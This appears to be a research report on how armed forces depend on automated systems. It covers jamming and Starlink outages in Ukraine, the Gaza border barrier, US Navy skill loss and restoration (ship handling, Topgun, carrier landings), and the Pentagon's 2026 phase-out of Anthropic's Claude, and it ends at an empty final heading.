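| Pilots lost contact with drones | Software that completes the attack | Machine |
| Russian weapons lost satellite signals | Cameras and stored images | Machine |
| Russian inertial guidance drifted | Magnetometer | Machine |

None of the eight responses gave the whole task back to people. By this count, six were new or modified machines, and one relied more on human gunnery, which usually still involved a computer.

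The count is skewed towards machines because governments announce contracts and journalists photograph wreckage, while a platoon that switches to a map rarely gets reported. The count also concerns weapons, where manual skill can do least. Manufacturers add to the imbalance. In *Shield AI president* (Taylor, 2026), the company's president claims that the vast majority of military systems, "if not 99%", fail when an enemy jams GPS and communications, and offers his company's AI pilot as the solution. He gives no data for the figure.

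Human judgment mattered more when units lost contact with headquarters. Military Times reported in July 2026 that Russian electronic warfare sometimes forced junior Ukrainian leaders to make important decisions with incomplete information and little guidance. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, warned in the same article that as veterans of its recent wars retire, the United States is losing people who know how quickly communications can fail in combat.

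### Two sudden losses of Starlink

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, connects much of the Ukrainian army. Drone crews use it to send live video to their headquarters, where commanders choose targets and direct artillery. On 24 July 2025 the service failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed a fault in the software that runs its core network, not an enemy attack.

Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said that Starlink was down along the entire front. According to Reuters, he also said that crews carried out missions without a video feed and used attack drones for reconnaissance. They could do this because a pilot normally controls a small drone over a direct link, while Starlink carries the video to everyone else. The units could still fight, but their headquarters could see less of the fighting.

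Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of a system that collects video from thousands of drone crews, told Reuters that an army without an internet connection loses practically all its ability to conduct combat operations. Brovdi's account suggests that this overstates the effect of an outage of a few hours. It might be closer to the truth after a few days, once headquarters no longer knew where their own units were, but SpaceX restored the service before the outage lasted that long.

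Russian troops lost access to Starlink in February 2026, when SpaceX and the Ukrainian government introduced a list of approved terminals and blocked all others in Ukraine. The troops had been using terminals obtained through intermediaries, some of them mounted on drones, and SpaceX did not intend to restore their access. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser, called the result a catastrophe for Russian command and said that assaults had stopped in many places. As an official of one side, he had an interest in making the damage sound large.

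The movement of the front gives some independent support. An AFP analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that Ukraine retook about 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, an unusually fast advance. The institute thought Ukrainian troops were probably taking advantage of the Starlink cut-off. But the analysis cannot separate the effect of the cut-off from other possible reasons for the advance.

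Russian soldiers still had radios, cables and messengers, and they set up wireless relays and terminals for Russia's own satellites. Units recovered mostly by replacing Starlink piecemeal with whatever they could get, so their recovery is hard to date. The disruption clearly lasted much longer than the 2025 outage.

### Israel's border with Gaza on 7 October 2023

In 2021, Israel finished a new barrier around Gaza that combined a fence with underground sensors, radar, cameras and remote-controlled machine guns. Soldiers, mostly young women, watched the cameras from control rooms, and operators there could fire the guns. The system was only partly automated, but it let a small number of people guard a long border.

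Hamas first used drones to drop explosives on the cameras, guns and communications towers, and gunmen then broke through the fence in dozens of places, The New York Times reported a few days later. They also overran the base at Re'im, which housed the headquarters responsible for the border. The army quickly lost its view of the fence, its remote weapons and much of its command.

The remaining soldiers could still use their rifles, and many did. Local volunteer squads, police and off-duty soldiers joined them, often on their own initiative, but they lacked numbers and information. The New York Times found in December 2023 that soldiers had organised themselves through improvised WhatsApp groups, and that the army had no plan for an attack on this scale. Help took many hours to reach some villages. The army announced on 9 October that it had regained control of the border communities, and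 the next day that it had largely secured the fence. The attack killed about 1,200 people.

Lost skill explains little of this. Intelligence officers had misjudged Hamas's intentions, it was a holiday, and the army had stationed few troops on the border, partly because commanders trusted the barrier. Even a unit perfectly practised in working without cameras would have been too small. The army had become dependent on the barrier by letting it replace staffed posts, and it recovered by bringing in troops from elsewhere. That took two to three days, even though no base in Israel is very far away.

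### Why an enemy attacks what a force relies on

Hamas chose its first targets well because it knew what the defence depended on. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist and former US Air Force officer, calls this problem the capability-vulnerability paradox. Digital systems make a force more powerful, but as the force moves from benefiting from them to depending on them, they also become more attractive targets. She described the paradox in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, a 2016 report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

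The National Interest's *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox* lists long-range strike, precision targeting, surveillance and joint operations among the capabilities these systems make possible. An enemy who disables a shared network might weaken all of them at once.

Schneider developed the argument further in a 2019 article on military revolutions. The danger arises when a force depends heavily on a capability and its adversary can exploit that capability's weaknesses. The adversary then has a reason to strike first, and the dependent force may also want to strike first, while its systems still work. Schneider argues that centralised systems that need a lot of data make the problem worse.

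Manual competence can protect a network as well as replace it, provided the enemy knows the force has it. Suppose a force destroys 100 targets a day with its network and 30 without it, and an attack on the network has an even chance of succeeding. The enemy can expect the attack to save 35 targets a day (0.5 × 70). If the force trains until it can destroy 80 targets a day without the network, the expected number saved falls to 10 (0.5 × 20), and the attack may no longer be worthwhile. For weapons that have no manual fallback, only sturdier or more varied equipment can deter attacks in this way.

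The argument also means that peacetime reliability is a poor guide to how often a force will need its fallback. A satellite link that fails by accident for three hours a year may fail on the first morning of a war because an enemy planned it. The paradox does not cover every loss, since a software fault caused the Starlink outage and a supplier's decision caused the Russian cut-off. A weakness also does not have to start a war. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting when they began to jam most of these weapons, and by then jamming carried little extra risk.

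The closest match to the first strike Schneider describes came on 24 February 2022, when an attack disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Ukrainian military used the network. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. Viktor Zhora, a Ukrainian cyber security official, at first spoke of a huge loss in communications. He later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the effect had been smaller, because the army communicated mainly by landline and kept the satellite link as a backup.

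## Which other manual skills did forces restore, and which did they let go?

The US Navy brought back sextant training without waiting for a disaster. It rebuilt ship handling and air combat skills only after sailors and pilots had died. But it has let its jet pilots stop practising carrier landings without the flight software that now does much of the fine control.

### Ship handling and the 2017 collisions

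Until 2003, new officers bound for the Navy's surface ships took a classroom course lasting several months in Newport, Rhode Island. That year the Navy replaced the course with computer discs for them to study aboard their first ship, which saved money and got them to sea sooner. Their captains and senior shipmates were supposed to teach them ship handling on the job. In 2012 the Navy brought back a shorter classroom course of about eight weeks. By 2017, though, an officer who had started with the discs could have 14 years of service and be teaching newer officers.

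The discs replaced instructors, and no machine had taken over the handling of ships, so this was institutional skill loss. For officers who never had proper lessons, it was also never-skilling.

Two destroyers then collided with merchant ships within ten weeks. On 17 June 2017, USS Fitzgerald and a container ship collided off Japan, and seven sailors died. The Navy's findings, reported in gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Releases Report on Preventable USS Fitzgerald*, included failures of ordinary seamanship in navigation practice, basic watchkeeping and the use of available navigation tools.

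On 21 August, USS John S. McCain was approaching Singapore before dawn. The helmsman controlled both steering and speed from a touchscreen. The captain wanted a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take the throttles so the helmsman could concentrate on steering. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the sailors accidentally moved the steering to the lee helmsman's station as well. They also uncoupled the throttles, so each propeller had its own control.

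The helmsman could no longer steer from his station and thought the ship had lost steering. When ordered to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the port propeller, according to the findings in PassageMaker. The starboard propeller kept pushing and swung the ship to port, into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the crew could have steered throughout. Its summary, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, adds that the steering system was in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of steering control. A backup mode can therefore be more dangerous than the normal mode if the crew does not fully understand it.

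The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was the Navy's weak oversight of the destroyer, which led to poor training and bridge procedures. The title of Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* therefore overstates the finding. The NTSB did find that the touchscreen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors," as Professional Mariner reported. A sailor with a lever in each hand can feel when one is further back than the other, but with a touchscreen he has to see the difference on the display.

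Nobody appears to have compared the ship handling of officers trained on the discs with that of their predecessors, so it is uncertain how much the discs contributed to either collision.

### Putting the levers back

The Navy surveyed its crews after the collisions, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. It decided to return its destroyers to physical throttles and a traditional helm, USNI News reported in *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). According to Naval Technology, shipbuilders had made many of the original design choices because the Navy set few specific requirements for its bridges.

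Task & Purpose reported that the Navy planned to begin the refits in the summer of 2020 with USS Ramage. TechSpot's *The US Navy is replacing touchscreen controls with mechanical versions* named USS Ted Stevens as the first new destroyer that would have physical throttles from the start. The Navy does not appear to have published a count of refitted ships since then, so it is unclear how many destroyers now have physical throttles.

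Of these cases, the Navy's refit comes closest to a reversal, because it brought back the older kind of control for everyday use rather than as a backup. But sailors had also set the speed and course themselves when they used touchscreens, so the refit changed how they gave commands to the ship without returning any automated task to them.

The Navy took longer to change its training than to decide on throttles. In October 2020 it set up Mariner Skills Training Centers in San Diego and Norfolk. *A new era of maritime excellence* (Goulette, 2026) reports that officers received about 300 hours in bridge simulators before then and can now expect more than 800. New officers take a six-week course in running a bridge watch after their basic course, and a three-week course later. They must also pass formal assessments at set points in their careers, whereas the Navy had often treated time on the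 job as proof of competence.

Retired captains and civilian master mariners teach at the centres. Instructors can recreate past accidents in the simulators, watch officers make mistakes and correct them, whereas in 2003 the Navy used computers in place of instructors. Goulette, who writes for the Navy's own surface warfare school, gives hours of training but no collision rates or test scores, so the figures show a large effort but not how much officers have improved.

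### Dogfighting over Vietnam

When American pilots first met North Vietnamese MiG fighters in 1965, many had barely practised dogfighting, the close, turning combat in which each pilot tries to get behind the other. The Pentagon had expected fighters to find each other by radar and fire missiles from long range. Its main fighter, the F-4 Phantom, had no gun. The Navy had closed its last gunnery training unit for fleet pilots in 1960.

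The missiles did far worse than expected. Operational tests before the war suggested that the radar-guided Sparrow would hit 71 per cent of the time and the heat-seeking Sidewinder 65 per cent. According to Angevine's *Adapting to Disruption* (2020), crews in the bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968 fired about 330 Sparrows for about 27 kills, a success rate of roughly 8 per cent, and the early Sidewinder succeeded about 15 per cent of the time. Testers had mostly fired at drones flying straight at high altitude, using missiles that technicians had stored and maintained with unusual care.

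Missiles were only part of the reason air combat practice had lapsed. The Air Force was preparing to fight the Soviet Union, and its standard six-month training period included more than 100 ground-attack flights but only six for air combat. It also restricted hard manoeuvring for safety. Its yearly aircraft losses had fallen from 824 in 1951 to 262 in 1965, and no commander wanted them to rise again. These other causes make it hard to tell how much automation contributed, just as counterinsurgency does for the decline of artillery skills.

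In 1968 the head of the Navy, Admiral Thomas Moorer, ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why its pilots were shooting down so few MiGs and how to triple their performance. One of the main findings of the *Ault Report* was that crews often fired missiles from distances or angles that kept them from reaching their targets, because the crews did not know the weapon well enough. Most of the report dealt with improving the missiles, but a short section recommended a school for air combat.

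The school, Topgun, began as a department of an existing training squadron near San Diego. Its first class arrived on 3 March 1969, when the school ran from a trailer behind a hangar, according to Historic Wings (2013). The Navy could start so quickly because some of its pilots had never stopped practicing dogfighting. Those who flew the F-8, an older fighter with guns, had developed their own training before the war, and some of them helped Ault with his report. By mid-1972, more than 200 aviators had trained at Topgun and could teach their squadrons.

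Topgun students flew against aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance. They learned to get into position for a Sidewinder shot and to avoid relying on the Sparrow. The Navy never put a gun on its F-4s. Topgun restored the skill of manoeuvring, which made the Sidewinder more useful.

### Did Topgun cause the improvement?

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in late 1968, and large-scale air combat resumed in 1972. The table uses Angevine's figures for the months before the halt and for the final 13 months of major combat.

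| Service and period | MiGs shot down | Aircraft lost to MiGs | Kill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, October 1967 to October 1968 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Navy F-4s, January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 | 2 | 12 to 1 |
| Air Force, October 1967 to March 1968 | 27 | 24 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Air Force, January 1972 to January 1973 | 48 | 24 | 2 to 1 |

Angevine concludes that training was the key difference. Air Force crews interviewed after the war thought so too, and Navy pilots said that the MiGs were easier to fight than their Topgun instructors. Angevine also writes that the Air Force ratio declined in 1972, though it rose compared with the last months before the halt.

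The Navy lost so few aircraft that a third loss would have cut its kill ratio from 12 to 8. Still, if the chance of losing a fight had been the same in both periods, a shift this large in the Navy's favour would occur only about one time in fifty. That calculation assumes the fights were independent, which they were not, because the Navy shot down eight MiGs on 10 May 1972 alone.

William Sayers, a former US defence intelligence analyst, gives a different explanation in HistoryNet. Navy aircraft came in from the sea, where radar ships could warn them of MiGs. Most Air Force bombers came overland from Thailand, so enemy radar detected them early and could guide MiG-21s in behind them. Dogfighting practice does not help a pilot who never sees the MiG, and Sayers reports that in 81 per cent of American air combat losses the crew noticed the attack too late or not at all.

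In August 1972 the Air Force opened Teaball, a centre that combined radar and intercepted enemy radio traffic to warn pilots of MiGs. Air Force fighters on dedicated anti-MiG patrols then shot down 15 MiGs and lost one aircraft, although the service had no equivalent of Topgun. But pilots now depended on Teaball. Its radio relay sometimes failed, and at least three of the six aircraft the Air Force lost to MiGs in this period went down while it was not working.

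Geography can explain much of the gap between the two services, but it cannot explain why the Navy improved, since its carriers were in the same waters in 1968 and 1972. The Navy had also upgraded its ships' radar in early 1967, before its worst months. Other things did change, however:

- The Navy had a better missile. Its newest Sidewinder scored 23 kills from 50 shots, while the Air Force's newest version scored four from 31 attempts.
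- North Vietnam sent many of its older MiG-17s against the Navy on 10 May 1972, then largely withdrew them. The Navy fought only 22 decisive battles with the more dangerous MiG-21 in the whole war.
- Navy pilots returned for several cruises and brought their experience with them. The Air Force avoided sending anyone twice until everyone had gone once, and the average time its pilots had spent in their type of aircraft fell from more than 500 hours in 1965 to 240 in 1968.

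Sayers calculates that on anti-MiG patrols alone, the Navy's kill ratio was 6.4 to 1 over the whole war and 8.7 to 1 after Topgun began. This suggests a real improvement, but a smaller one than the jump from 1.5 to 12. Topgun probably helped, but the available numbers don't show how much.

### How software changed the carrier landing

A jet landing on a carrier has to follow a slope of about three degrees down to a moving deck and catch a wire with its tailhook. The angle of the nose matters as much as the jet's path. If the nose is too high, the hook catches a wire before the wheels touch down, which slams the jet onto the deck. If the nose is too low, the hook can skip over the wires, and the pilot has to take off and try again, which the Navy calls a bolter.

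In the older method, correcting the slope also disturbs the aircraft's speed and angle, so the pilot has to correct those too. A pilot could make as many as 300 tiny adjustments in the last seconds of an approach, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Implementing Precision Landing Mode*. With Precision Landing Mode, when the pilot moves the stick, software moves the flaps to raise or lower the flight path and holds the nose steady. Pilots who know the system often need fewer than ten corrections. They still fly the approach, but they no longer have to manage the slope and the angle at the same time.

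Only one of 598 landing attempts with the software ended in a bolter, and the share of successful attempts rose from 92 to 98 per cent. Early versions did not work after certain faults, but the upgrade that the Navy began fielding in 2020 does, even when one engine has failed, according to NAVAIR's *Navy's latest flight control technology sustains safety in the skies* (2021). New F/A-18 Super Hornet pilots have since trained with the software from their first day in the aircraft, and the first of them qualified at sea in February 2021, according to Stratchko's *Super Hornet FRS Squadron Marks a First, Qualifies Naval Aviators Using PLM* (2021).

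### Why did the Navy let the practice go?

For decades, student jet pilots had to land a T-45 training jet on a carrier before they could earn their wings. The last class with this requirement qualified in March 2025. Students now make their first carrier landing after graduation, in replacement squadrons that teach them to fly a front-line jet. *Navy ends carrier landings as a requirement to earn 'Wings of Gold'* (White, 2025) reported the change that August, citing the Navy.

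The T-45 lacks Precision Landing Mode, so students were spending weeks on a landing method they would not use again. It was also the last aircraft that future fighter pilots routinely landed on a ship without the software. The Navy attributed the decision to better technology in the fleet and the need to train pilots faster, according to a statement in TWZ's *Carrier Qualifications Axed From Graduation Requirements For New Navy Fighter Pilots*. Money was also a factor. Lieutenant Commander Trevor Phillips-Levine, a naval aviator, said in Sandboxx's *The Navy's plan for its next trainer jet* that providing a carrier for this training cost more than $1 million a day.

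Phillips-Levine also described a trial between 2022 and 2024 in which some pilots skipped the student landings. They did worse at the procedures for operating around a ship, but not at the landing itself. If he is right, better briefings could close much of the gap. But this is one officer's summary, and he didn't give landing scores or say how many pilots took part.

Data from before the software show why the unaided skill would be hard to maintain. Officers on the deck grade every carrier landing, and *Skill Acquisition and Decay in Aircraft Carrier Landings* (Panella, Roberts and Utterberg, 2021) analysed 570,698 records from 1,713 pilots. Most of the decline in F/A-18 pilots' grades came between 10 and 50 days after their last practice. After gaps of 20 days or less, pilots regained their usual standard by their tenth landing. After longer gaps, they did not fully recover on average within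 ten landings, though the researchers suspected poor records were the cause. To keep unaided landing as a fallback, the Navy might need every pilot to practise it every few weeks, and each landing wears out the aircraft a little.

The same study found that students' grades on practice landings ashore in the T-45 barely predicted their performance on their first carrier landings in an F/A-18. The correlation was 0.11, so the practice grades accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation. The practice could still have helped every student by a similar amount, which the correlation would not show. Students did improve steeply as they repeated it.

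One critic, an experienced Navy fighter pilot, told TWZ in 2020 that "carrier qualification is more than catching the wire," citing the radio calls, the traffic pattern and the stress. Other critics include executives at Sierra Nevada Corporation, who argue that pilots fall back on muscle memory on a dark, stormy night. The company hopes to sell the Navy a trainer for practising carrier landings.

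The U.S. Naval Institute article accepts that the Navy may eventually lose the manual skill altogether, but argues that the skill would have no use because any electrical fault serious enough to disable the software would also make a manual landing impossible. This argument is strong where the same fault disables both methods, but weaker against a flaw in the landing software itself, which could force every squadron to stop using the mode while the jets could still fly. An F-35C that struck a flight deck in 2022 gives some idea of the risk. Phillips-Levine said investigators blamed the pilot, who had not switched the landing mode on.

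The practice has not stopped completely. In late June 2026, 26 students landed T-45s on USS Dwight D. Eisenhower, but only two were future fighter pilots, according to *Carrier Qualifications Still Happening For A Few Navy Fighter Pilots In Training* (Trevithick, 2026). Seven were foreign students. The other 17 were going to fly the E-2, a propeller-driven radar plane that does not yet have such landing software. The Navy is working on a landing upgrade for the E-2, so E-2 pilots may also stop needing to know how to land unaided.

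No published results yet compare the landings of pilots who skipped the student requirement with those of earlier classes. At the next stage of training, the replacement squadrons that now teach the first carrier landing are producing too few pilots. Laird (2026), in *Fixing the machine*, attributes the wider problem to shortages of aircraft and instructors and to years of backlog, and does not blame the added landings.

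### What made restoration possible?

The three cases differ most in how the Navy came to know about the loss and in whether it wanted the skill back.

| | Ship handling | Air combat | Carrier landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What replaced the skill or its teaching | Discs for instructors, touchscreens for levers | Guided missiles | Software that steadies the approach |
| How the Navy noticed the loss | Two fatal collisions | Poor results against MiGs | It expected the loss and accepted it |
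| Who still had the skill | Retired captains and civilian mariners | F-8 pilots | Older jet pilots and E-2 pilots |
| Time to restore | About three years from the collisions to the new training centres | Less than a year from Ault's appointment to the first class | Not attempted |
| Did the machine stay? | Electronic controls stayed, but the Navy planned to replace touchscreen throttles | Yes | Yes |

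Both restorations followed losses that nobody could ignore. Commanders could not dispute a hole in a destroyer's side the way they might dispute a report on falling standards. Yet such losses were neither necessary nor sufficient for restoring a skill. Sextant training resumed without one, and the Air Force suffered as visibly as the Navy over Vietnam but did not create its first squadron to play the enemy in training until October 1972.

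The Air Force was slower than the Navy to change its training, although it had much the same evidence and could have borrowed the Navy's experts. It decided early that its problem was mainly technical. It also kept an outdated four-aircraft formation, partly because officers associated the two-aircraft alternative with the Navy. Proposals to change its training failed during the war because it needed every pilot and aircraft for combat, so a force may find it hardest to rebuild a skill when it most needs it. The Navy had the support of its most senior officer and could use the pause in the bombing to start Topgun.

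Both restorations took less time because experts were still available. Topgun needed only a handful of pilots who could teach others, and the training centres could hire people who had commanded ships for years. If the Navy had retired all its F-8s and dispersed their pilots before the war, it might have had nobody ready to carry out Ault's recommendation.

Restoring a manual skill also requires equipment that allows it. The Navy could put levers back on a destroyer's bridge without building a new ship, and Topgun could start with borrowed aircraft. The Air Force, however, had difficulty even replacing one missile with another. It had wired its new F-4D to carry only the Falcon, which performed so badly that technicians had to rewire the aircraft for an older Sidewinder. The Navy had a much better Sidewinder, but it did not fit Air Force launchers.

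The choice of the next training jet could matter more for carrier landing than the 2025 decision to drop the student requirement. The Navy still has just under 200 T-45s, which can land on ships, and expects to fly them until 2040. Until then, it could restore the requirement if it found the carrier time and instructors. The replacement jet will not have to touch down even in practice carrier landings ashore, according to TWZ's *Navy's T-45 Replacement Will Not Be Capable Of Making Carrier Landing Touch And Goes*. Students would break off the approach in the air and learn the touchdown by other means, such as simulators. Once the T-45s are gone, the Navy might have to buy or redesign an aircraft before it could teach students to land on carriers again.

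These cases make recovery of lost skills look more common than it is, because a restoration leaves behind inquiries, new schools and articles, while a skill that disappears leaves almost no record. Suppose a force lets 20 manual skills go, then needs four of them in a war and restores all four. A historian who studies restorations will find only successes and have no reason to look for the other 16. Some of those may never matter again, as the Navy expects of the unaided carrier landing, but others may be as important as dogfighting was in 1965. The force will not know which until it needs them.

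## What did the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 show?

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Many military users had already come to rely on Claude, which Pentagon staff were using to search intelligence, help find targets and write software. The Pentagon had six months to remove it. In October, more than a month after that deadline, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

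### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

Much of the military's use of Claude ran through the Maven Smart System, a platform the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. Analysts use Maven to go through satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. People familiar with the system told the BBC that Claude and other language models received this data and helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish report on the BBC's findings.

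*Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products* (Judson, Wingrove and Eastland) reported that in the second half of 2024, Palantir negotiated a deal to use Anthropic's tools. The military began using Claude in its operations the same year, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Gov, a set of models built to handle classified material, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers*. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon allowed in classified settings.

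Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said its leaders noticed this dependence only in January 2026. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if the software refused to work in the next fight. He described "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

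The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic could not switch off a model the Pentagon had already installed. But a military user also needs new versions, and an appeals court later pointed out that Anthropic shapes each one through training. A force can therefore depend on a supplier even when the supplier cannot disable the models it has already delivered.

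Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon argued that it had its own rules for the tools it bought and could not settle each grey area with a private company. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible.

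### From the order to the removal

US officials' statements conflicted on how easily the Pentagon could manage without Claude. Trump wrote "We don't need it". At a meeting three days earlier, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from, but he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and raised the possibility of legally compelling Anthropic to supply it. A senior official had also warned that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

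Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, so he planned from the start to replace Claude with other AI. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth's six months ended on 27 August and the 180 days on 2 September.

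The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, and American forces kept using Claude in the war to find possible targets quickly. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving off its Anthropic tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Marine Corps had already decided by 20 March not to use Claude in Maven, one of its colonels told Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

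In May, American troops and 30 partner nations trained in Morocco in an exercise called African Lion. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) cites several military and industry sources who said that Maven's interface relied on Claude, which let staff query the data in plain English. The phase-out deadline was still more than three months away, so using Claude in the exercise did not violate it.

On 10 September, after both deadlines had passed, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved to other models and that the department would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or the amount of work, so the rest could have included some of the heaviest use.

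A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A month earlier, a district judge had struck down a separate designation under a different law, but the appeals court's ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request in November.

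In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC's sources said that staff had still been using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence work the week before. Michael was more guarded in November, when an interviewer asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he replied, adding that it was not using Claude for its supply chain either, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog post about a CNBC interview. His answer did not rule out other uses, but he did not confirm any.

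The accounts also conflict over Maven. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". That could fit with what CBS News heard in May if the work moved in June or July. It is harder to reconcile with the BBC's sources, who described Claude as part of Maven and said the department was still using Claude in the autumn. But TVN24 does not give a date for Claude's last use inside Maven, and staff may have been using it elsewhere by the autumn. Michael had an interest in making the removal look quick, and the BBC's sources were anonymous, so the date of Maven's move remains uncertain.

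### Why did it take more than seven months?

The Pentagon did not explain why it had missed its deadline. Four possible causes would each call for a different remedy.

| Possible cause | How it would delay removal | What would shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for Claude | Users put off giving up a tool they think is better | A rival model they like as much, or stricter enforcement |
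| Technical integration | Engineers have to rebuild software around another model | Software that can already work with several models |
| Certification | The replacement needs security approval before it can run on military networks | Approving alternatives in advance |
| Lost human skill | Staff cannot do the work without an AI model | Retraining and regular practice |

There is good evidence that many users preferred Claude, at least at first. In March, a Reuters article carried by Military Times quoted Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors who were reluctant to give it up. One contractor called Claude "the best" and said Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows (series of automated tasks).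 But another official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it.

Michael said that by September Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own policy, and the Pentagon has not published a test comparing the models on military work. If he was right, a preference for Claude can explain some of the stalling in March, but not why people were still using it in the autumn.

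Complaints about the replacements can also concern how the Pentagon installed them. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to missing features. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, did not let the official build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) or use AI inside an email inbox. Claude might also have been slow without those features.

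The evidence is strongest for technical integration as a barrier to removal. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used many prompts (written instructions that software sends to a model) and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Another model may answer the same prompt in a different format or leave something out, which can break the next step in a workflow. Engineers therefore have to test the whole chain and often rewrite it. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose the agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data.

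Officials on both sides of the argument accepted that Claude was hard to separate from other systems. Michael said it had become "deeply embedded", partly because Anthropic's rivals had been less active in sending engineers to work alongside customers. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration with Maven had made it hard to remove quickly. Nobody has published how many hours Palantir's engineers spent on the change, so it is unknown how much of the delay integration caused.

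Certification probably caused some delay too, but the evidence is weaker. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that approving a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. Counting from the February order, that would have meant finishing between February and August 2027, but the department said it had finished in October 2026.

Saunders's estimate may apply to a complete new system, but changing the model inside an approved platform could need less checking. The Pentagon had also started early, reaching a deal with OpenAI and bringing xAI into its classified work by 7 March, according to Ma. It is unclear how much of the approval process officials shortened or carried out in parallel, so the estimate is a poor guide to the actual delay.

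These reports contain almost no evidence that staff had lost skills. None of the officials and contractors in them said that staff had forgotten how to do the work. The closest thing to a test came in March, when one official told Reuters that staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, which Claude had previously done for them. Staff found the change wasteful, but they could still do the work. Excel is also software, but it leaves the person to decide what to look for and how.

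The staff had also had little time to forget how to work without Claude. Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership in November 2024, about 16 months before the order. If a fifth of the analysts left each year, about three-quarters of those at work in February 2026 would have been there before Claude arrived (0.8^1.33 ≈ 0.74) and could remember an earlier way of working.

Without AI, the larger problem might have been speed. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that during African Lion his operations centre made a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. To match that pace, a headquarters working the old way would need 40 to 60 teams. He was describing one decision in an exercise, made with the whole platform, so the comparison cannot show how much Claude contributed. The slower time dates from before the platform, when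 staff were in full practice, so retraining would not close the gap.

Some people also delayed because they expected the order to be withdrawn. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to slow the phase-out, expecting the two sides to settle before the deadline. Contractors were considering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. They had some reason to expect a settlement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had continued to pursue a contract with Anthropic immediately after blacklisting it. This cause of delay is unrelated to the technology, and a commander whose staff believed an order was final might get faster results.

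### Did people take the work back?

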